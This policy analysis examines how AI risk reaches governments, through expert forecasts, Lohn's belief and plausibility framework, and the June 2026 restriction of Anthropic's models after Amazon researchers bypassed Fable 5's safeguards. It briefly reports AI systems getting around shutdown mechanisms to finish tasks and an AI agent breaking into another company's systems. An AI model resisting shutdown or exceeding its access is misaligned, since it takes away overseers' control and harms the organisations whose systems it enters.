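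The advice is less helpful for precautions that are useful only if the danger is real. Nobody would buy fire insurance if it had to be worthwhile even for a house that could never burn. Narayanan and Kapoor don't always follow their own rule either. They recommend cautiously encouraging open AI models for now, while accepting that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That is reasonable only if the danger from such an AI is small enough, so their recommendation depends on the probability they wanted to avoid.

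The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) sets a higher standard of proof for "extraordinary" government action. According to a summary by Downes, who disagrees with the argument, such action tends to have three features: it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but haven't yet seen, it restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal processes of government. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. A law that required testing before release would have the first feature but not the third. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense for AI-assisted fraud, because a government can learn from the first cases, but it makes much less sense for a risk whose first case could be a catastrophe.

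### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion would bring experts' estimates closer together. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the test, a structured debate in April and May 2023 between 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The concerned participants were all subject experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The Institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between their estimates does not measure how divided experts are in general.

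For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. An "existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. The table gives the median for each group.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
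| The same forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups' estimates started 250-fold apart and ended about 170-fold apart. Many participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem.

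Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that the answer would, on average, close only 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Questions about AI's effect on the economy in the next few years were even less useful as cruxes.

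The two groups wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. AI systems have since got around shutdown mechanisms to finish their tasks, so the same people might give different answers now.

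Four disagreements remained:

- how soon AI will be far more capable than people at everything that matters
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would be difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Their disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that humans, as a more intelligent species, had wiped out many of the large mammals they met.

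This list is more useful to a minister than the two percentages. If the third disagreement matters most, she could pay for studies like RAND's and for better defences against pandemics. The fourth disagreement depends partly on her own actions.

Many sceptics also thought their own low forecasts were worryingly high. If the catastrophe is extinction, the sceptics' median forecast of 0.12% amounts to 9.6 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. Cutting the risk by a hundredth would save 96,000 expected lives by that forecast and 16 million by the concerned group's median. At $1 million a life, that would be worth $96 billion or $16 trillion. Both groups could therefore support a $10 billion programme, but only the concerned group could support slowing AI down at a cost of several trillion dollars.

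Narayanan and Kapoor would say this calculation shows the danger of using such numbers. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. When the possible loss is this large, an invented effect of one hundredth would justify almost any spending.

### A die with three hidden sides

Lohn (2026) suggests in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that some of the disagreement may come from asking for a probability at all. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants policymakers to keep asking for it, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

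He explains the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. What is the chance of rolling a star?

- *Belief* is the share of the possibilities that the evidence supports. You know of one star, so your belief is 1/6.
- *Plausibility* is the share that the evidence does not rule out. Only two sides are definitely blank, so the plausibility is 4/6.
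- The probability is 1/3 if you assume that the hidden sides are like the visible ones.

Lohn writes the evidence as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other figures follow from them:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C ÷ (C + N)

A single probability can therefore describe very different states of knowledge. The concerned group's initial 25% could stand for either of these:

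| Certain it will happen, certain it won't, ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert who gives the first set of numbers thinks she knows everything relevant and that the rest is chance. An expert who gives the second knows almost nothing, and the little evidence he has is three to one against a catastrophe. A minister might reasonably act on the first estimate and pay for research on the second, as with the two teams that both put the grid attack at 12%.

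The sceptics and the concerned group could even agree about the evidence for a catastrophe. Written as [belief, disbelief, uncertainty], [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the sceptics' probability of 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the concerned group's 25%, but belief is 0.05% in both. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much is unknown. Lohn thinks the participants' arguments suggest that their beliefs did differ, but nobody asked them the questions that would show whether they did.

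His formula for probability leaves out the ignorance, but another common rule splits it equally between the two outcomes. Under that rule, the chance of a star is 5/12, or 42%, and the expert who knows almost nothing should say 49.9% instead of 25%. So an analyst can't work backwards from a published probability to the three numbers without knowing which rule the expert used.

Ignorance about AI is also much harder to measure than ignorance about the die. We know that three of the die's six sides are hidden, but nobody knows how many factors affect AI risk, so we can't tell what share of them we are missing.

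### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Lohn shows that the result of combining their estimates depends on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%.

If they mean that they are certain there will be no catastrophe, their numbers are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying them shows how far the experts agree:

- both say catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
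- both say no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- they conflict: (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29

*Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Both rules give a lower belief in catastrophe than either expert did, because they treat the experts as independent sources and each expert gave strong evidence against a catastrophe.

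The table compares this with two other interpretations of the same statements. In the last row, an analyst thinks each expert is only 30% reliable and counts the other 70% as ignorance.

| What the experts mean by the remainder | Dempster: belief, plausibility | Yager: belief, plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | 4.2%, 4.2% | 3%, 32% |
| Ignorance | 32%, 100% | 32%, 100% |
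| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | 7.8%, 58% | 7.6%, 59% |

Two short statements have produced beliefs from 3% to 32%, depending on how they are interpreted. An analyst could alarm or reassure a minister by choosing the interpretation. If the two experts had read the same articles, neither rule would be suitable, because each would count the same evidence twice. Lohn recommends a kind of averaging for such cases, which gives a belief of 5.2% for the experts in the last row.

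Lohn admits that the rules can give strange results. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave an example much like this one. One investigator is 99% sure that a hostile state caused a blackout and gives 1% to an AI malfunction. Another is 99% sure that criminals did it and also gives 1% to a malfunction. The malfunction is the only explanation they both allow, so Dempster's rule makes it 100% certain, although both investigators thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule gives it 0.01% and counts the remaining 99.99% as ignorance, which is more sensible but not very useful.

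Lohn also concedes that, without probabilities, experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. Their answers might be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice giving them, and probability may still be the best tool. He mainly wants to make the discussion clearer.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom Lohn calls a frequent critic of the method, likes its "rich language for describing the evidence". But Lohn also cites his warning that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on the probability. For example, if the two experts both took their figures from the same article and the true probability was 20%, treating the remainder as ignorance would still give a combined belief of 32%. An official who took 32% as the lowest possible risk would be badly misled.

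Another weakness of plausibility as a guide to action is that an event nobody has studied has a plausibility close to 100%, whether it is an AI takeover or an alien landing. Lohn expects that high figures for AI may lead to more aggressive policy, but they would mostly measure how little anyone knew. A minister could sensibly use them to decide where to fund research, but not to judge which danger was greatest.

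Lohn does not report testing his two questions on officials, and he had not seen anyone else apply belief and plausibility to AI risk. The closest evidence is Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment at the National War College, in which officials sensibly used plain statements about what an estimate was based on. They judged probabilities such as 60% and 75%, so the experiment can't show how they would handle 0.1%. But it suggests that a minister could use the answers to Lohn's questions if analysts gave them in ordinary sentences. Writing "Belief 0.1%, plausibility 99.7%" would be riskier, because a busy official could easily mistake either figure for the probability.

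## What has moved governments to act on AI so far

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted access to two of the world's most capable AI models, a day after a company warned officials that its researchers had bypassed one model's safeguards. The department withdrew the order on 30 June. Few decisions about AI have followed a specific warning so quickly, so the case is a useful test of the claim that governments respond more to concrete demonstrations than to probabilities. But officials had other reasons to act against the models' developer, Anthropic, and they received much of the warning by telephone.

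### Claude Mythos Preview and the order of 2 June

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) explains that the model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic wanted the organisations to repair their systems before hackers had similar tools. The model found thousands of flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, according to The Next Web (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute judged the model substantially better at attacking computer systems than any it had tested before.

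American officials could see these abilities for themselves. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and government cybersecurity, was using Mythos even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). On 17 April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the model with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent worried that attacks using Mythos could threaten the financial system. He led the administration's response and helped secure an executive order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

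President Trump signed the order on 2 June. It asks AI companies to let the government examine new models before release, but companies can refuse, and the order gives the government no power to approve a model. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026), explains the danger by describing what advanced models can do, such as finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them, rather than how likely an attack is.

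The demonstration brought the subject to the president's attention, but lobbying seems to have shaped the resulting order. AI companies and sympathetic officials delayed it by objecting to government interference in releases. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. That looks more like a compromise between the two positions than an estimate of how long the tests take. The rest of the text hardly changed, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026).

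Demonstrations can also be exaggerated when people repeat them. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reports that an unnamed official then told the Associated Press that the model had found vulnerabilities within hours, during a controlled exercise. In the four-step account of the grid attack, the official's version roughly corresponds to finding a flaw in the operator's network, and the senator's to taking over its control systems. A minister who heard only the senator's version would overlook the steps in between.

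### One Friday in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, built on the same system. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking, but only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan, he also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

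At about 1:15 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. Lutnick told Amodei that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

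The letter gave no factual basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of the letter's legal grounds was a rule about an "unacceptable risk" that technology will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. So the letter implied a route to harm, but it did not show how likely that route was or how the Amazon researchers' discovery was connected to it.

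Officials gave their side mostly in anonymous interviews, including those in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic published its account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the night of the order and in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) on the day the order ended.

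| Point in dispute | Officials and their allies | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It opened up dangerous hacking abilities | It revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find |
| What was the evidence? | The government ran its own tests | By 12 June the company had received only "verbal evidence" |
| Had the government accepted the release? | Anthropic knew that a bypass was possible and released the model anyway | The government had explicitly approved the release |
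| Did the company refuse to fix the problem? | Yes; it did not take the warning seriously | No; officials gave no details, and it was willing to discuss them |

Some of the evidence from inside the government supports Anthropic. The Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 earlier and found no significant concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). Several officials called a report from Amazon misleading because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same worrying abilities. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request, thought the researchers had asked the sort of questions people normally ask when defending a system.

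However, Anthropic's first statement described the flaws as minor and already known, without mentioning that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The later account includes this, but adds that Anthropic found every other model it tested could do the same, including much weaker ones.

### Why the order was so drastic

Officials already distrusted Anthropic when the warning from Amazon arrived. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, which the administration approved. Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The White House threatened export controls over this before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had cut the firm off without needing the threat.

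Before the June order, Anthropic had already refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Trump called the company a "radical left, woke company" and told federal agencies to stop using its products. A White House official said this dispute had nothing to do with the order, but Senator Warner publicly doubted that the motive was national security, CyberScoop reported.

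Heuer's matrix is a good way to compare these explanations:

| Evidence | The bypass showed a danger | Officials were hostile to Anthropic | Officials had lost trust over foreign access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order came a day after Amazon's warning | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| GPT-5.5 stayed on the market, although it could do what the report showed | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Officials had threatened export controls before the bypass | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
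| OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| Officials lifted the order after new safeguards and promises of cooperation | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |

Lost trust conflicts least with the evidence, but all three explanations can be partly true. The bypass probably determined when officials acted, and distrust helps explain why they chose a drastic measure. One administration official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set. That would explain why officials treated GPT-5.5 differently if the bypass had exposed Mythos's full abilities, but Anthropic disputed that it had.

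Two reports about the NSA seem to conflict. The *Washington Post* reported that the agency had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release, while the *New York Times* reported that its officials took no part in the decision on 12 June. Both could be right if the agency argued for controls in general and others decided when to impose them. Another report, based on unnamed sources, said that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) notes that it was unclear what evidence the government had for this suspicion.

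### What changed by 30 June

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new automated filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. An American official told Axios that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main tester of AI models, rejected the first changes as inadequate. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if CAISI thought the old safeguards were strong in general but still wanted this gap closed.

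On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, he cited "significant progress" and reserved the right to change his mind, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later, he lifted the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

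Political opposition to the order had also grown. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter against it. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported their argument that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked whether other models had the same ability, what tests supported the decision, and what would persuade the department to reverse it.

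It is unclear which of these changes mattered most. If Anthropic's tests were right and the bypass added nothing to what hackers could already do, the new filter can't have reduced the danger much. The government would then have gained mainly promises of cooperation and a company more willing to respond to it.

### Whether the decisions were sound

Officials needed to know whether the bypass unlocked abilities that only Mythos had or ordinary ones that hackers could get elsewhere. Amazon's demonstration was poor evidence on this question, because researchers could have obtained the same result in either case.

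Invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose an official gives the serious hypothesis a 20% probability, and the demonstration had a 90% chance of succeeding if that hypothesis is true and 80% if it is false. The demonstration's success then raises the probability only to 22% under Bayes' rule. Suppose testers next use the bypass on a task that no other model can do, with a 70% chance of success if the hypothesis is true and 2% if it is false. Success would raise the probability from 22% to 91%, and failure would lower it to 8%.

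The official can then weigh the danger against the cost of a shutdown. Suppose each day offline costs users and the company $20 million. If the serious hypothesis is true, each day online carries a 0.5% chance of a $10 billion attack, which is an expected loss of $50 million. A shutdown is then worth its cost only if the probability of the serious hypothesis is above 40%, so the official should leave the model online during testing if the probability is 22% and take it down if it is 91%. But if the attack could cost $30 billion, the threshold falls to about 13%, and even at 22% she should shut the model down before testing.

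A brief emergency shutdown could have been reasonable, especially if officials had secret evidence that hostile states were using the bypass. Eighteen days of worldwide restrictions are much harder to justify, because officials could have repeated Amazon's test on rival models within a day or two. The order also took a tool away from people who defend computer systems. Its legal basis was doubtful too. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had previously told companies that remote access to software was not an export, and an Anthropic customer sued to overturn the order.

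The executive order of 2 June looks like a better decision. Testing models early is useful even if the danger is smaller than people feared, and 30 days of testing disrupts a developer less than a sudden recall. But the agencies had until August to create standard tests, so when the first hard case came within ten days, they had no agreed way to judge how serious it was.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a scale for rating such bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The first score would give officials the information they most needed on 12 June. But someone other than the developer would have to check that score, because a low one keeps the developer's product on sale.

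### The president's change of tone

Trump's public position shifted again in the autumn. On 14 September, according to the Associated Press, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". On 4 October he announced a task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early November, Reuters had quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China.

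He gave a reason in these remarks for limiting regulation but mentioned no forecast, test or incident that changed his mind, so crediting any particular warning would be a guess. The shift was also limited, since on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The choice of Clayton may still affect how the president hears about AI, because Clayton's office is responsible for Directive 203.

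### A warning of extinction and five imagined futures

Two other assessments had much less visible effect, although governments had asked for one and helped to organise the other.

In November 2022, the US State Department commissioned a $250,000 study from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials. The three people who wrote it spoke to more than 200 government employees, experts and AI company staff, and delivered a 247-page report in February 2024. They warned that advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species", according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*. They recommended that Congress ban training models above a certain computing power and require permission to train or release somewhat smaller ones.

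The study's first page carried a notice that its recommendations did not reflect the government's views. Greg Allen, a policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the ban without "some kind of exogenous shock". Later events partly fit this forecast. Mythos was a shock, and in June 2026 an official said that models at its level would have to go through the administration. But the government was restricting access to finished models, not the training of new ones, and nothing suggests that officials were following a plan from two years earlier.

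The study was vague in places. It warned that AI systems "could potentially" help with catastrophic attacks, which hedges twice and gives no probability. But a precise probability would probably not have got the recommendations adopted, because they would have made the AI industry's main activity illegal. Better wording would not have solved an earlier problem either. When the company's founders began briefing officials in 2021, the officials often agreed that the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible. Late that year the founders found a State Department bureau whose job included such risks, and it later commissioned the study.

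The Canadian government tried a different form. On 26 March 2025, its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe five possible situations in 2030:

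- AI progress has stalled, and existing systems are easier to control.
- Advanced AI is mostly under its users' control, but society depends on it and is vulnerable.
- Two or more rivals each control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people.
- A single actor controls the only superintelligence.
- Nobody can control the superintelligence.

The organisers deliberately asked "What if they occurred?" instead of how likely each scenario was. This can reveal dangers that a list of probable events would miss. Each scenario also came with possible responses, such as stronger cyber defences or arms control agreements. But a cabinet needs some idea of the five scenarios' relative likelihood to divide a budget among them. If the fourth had a 1% chance and the second 50%, preparing equally for both would usually make little sense, unless the fourth were far worse.

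Cass-Beggs and da Mota present their findings as preliminary and a starting point for discussion, so it would be unfair to judge the workshop by whether a law followed. It may have changed what some officials later noticed or asked about, but outsiders can't easily observe such changes.

Some officials have read much longer stories about AI. The best known is "AI 2027", in which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine month by month how AI companies might lose control of their systems. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list a 2025 study by Kokotajlo and colleagues among their examples of AI scenarios, but "AI 2027" came out about a week after the workshop, so participants can't have read the published version beforehand. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by one of Douthat's earlier guests, apparently Kokotajlo. This is good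 evidence that a narrative can reach a very senior reader, but it doesn't show that Vance believed the story or that it changed what he did.

### What 111 national security professionals think

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, suggests that many officials already think the danger from AI is large. Better communication of the risk might therefore not be enough to make governments act. The survey collected answers from 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Eighty-seven percent were serving or had served in the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of experience there.

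The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents said at least 10%. One in four put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10% or more. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave 2%, though the two surveys may have defined "catastrophe" differently. Of those who answered both questions, 61% thought the risk of catastrophe was at or above the level they considered acceptable.

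The respondents may also have meant different things by "outside human control". Thirty-nine percent were specifically concerned about people gradually handing decisions to AI, which is very different from a system that escapes and resists shutdown. Respondents disagreed about what form a loss of control would take and whether anyone would notice before it mattered. Someone who answered 75% and someone who answered 15% might therefore expect the same future and differ only in how they define "outside human control".

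The officials surveyed were also not a random sample, and more than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili's warning that the survey opened just after Anthropic announced Mythos, which may have raised the estimates, and closed just before an AI agent broke into another company's systems in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

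When asked what most weakens defences against AI threats, respondents cited slow responses, legal frameworks and poor coordination more than technology. They also agreed that the government does not have enough independent capacity to test AI systems. Both American cases fit these answers. At many of Gladstone's first briefings, officials thought that AI risk was another team's job. In June 2026, officials acted within a day but had no agreed test and no law written for the purpose.

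### Demonstrations against probabilities

At first sight, the record supports the claim that demonstrations work better. Mythos led to an executive order in about two months, and Amazon's warning led to a shutdown in about a day, while the 2024 study and the Canadian workshop had no comparable result.

But neither of the less effective assessments relied on a probability. The study's best-known warning described a worst case in words, and the workshop deliberately left out likelihood. These cases therefore compare demonstrations of what AI can do now with warnings about what it might do later. To show that numbers fail to move governments, we would need a case in which officials received a clear probability of a near-term harm, with an affordable remedy, and ignored it.

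The cases also differ in ways unrelated to form. Jassy runs one of the world's largest companies and could speak to the treasury secretary the same day, while Gladstone had four employees. Lutnick needed only to sign a letter, but Gladstone's main proposal required an act of Congress. Unlike in the research with Brazilian mayors, nobody assigned these warnings to officials at random, so we can't separate the effect of a demonstration from the effect of who presented it.

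Demonstrations that changed nothing are also easy to forget. GPT-5.5 could reportedly do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's test, but the government took no action against it. AI systems had also bypassed shutdown mechanisms in experiments before June 2026, and those results prompted nothing like the order against Anthropic.

There is still good reason to expect demonstrations to have an advantage. A minister can dismiss a forecast as speculation much more easily than a flaw that a model has just found in her own department's software. A demonstration also often identifies a particular product, its owner and something to fix, so officials know whom to call. These advantages help officials act quickly, but they apply equally to misleading demonstrations.

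Another test can usually correct a misleading demonstration. Officials who receive a report like Amazon's could ask CAISI to try the same tasks on the leading rival models and on the best model that anyone can download. Withdrawing one product will barely slow an attacker if all the models succeed, but if only the reported model does, the minister has a much stronger case for a shutdown and the developer will find it much harder to call the result minor.
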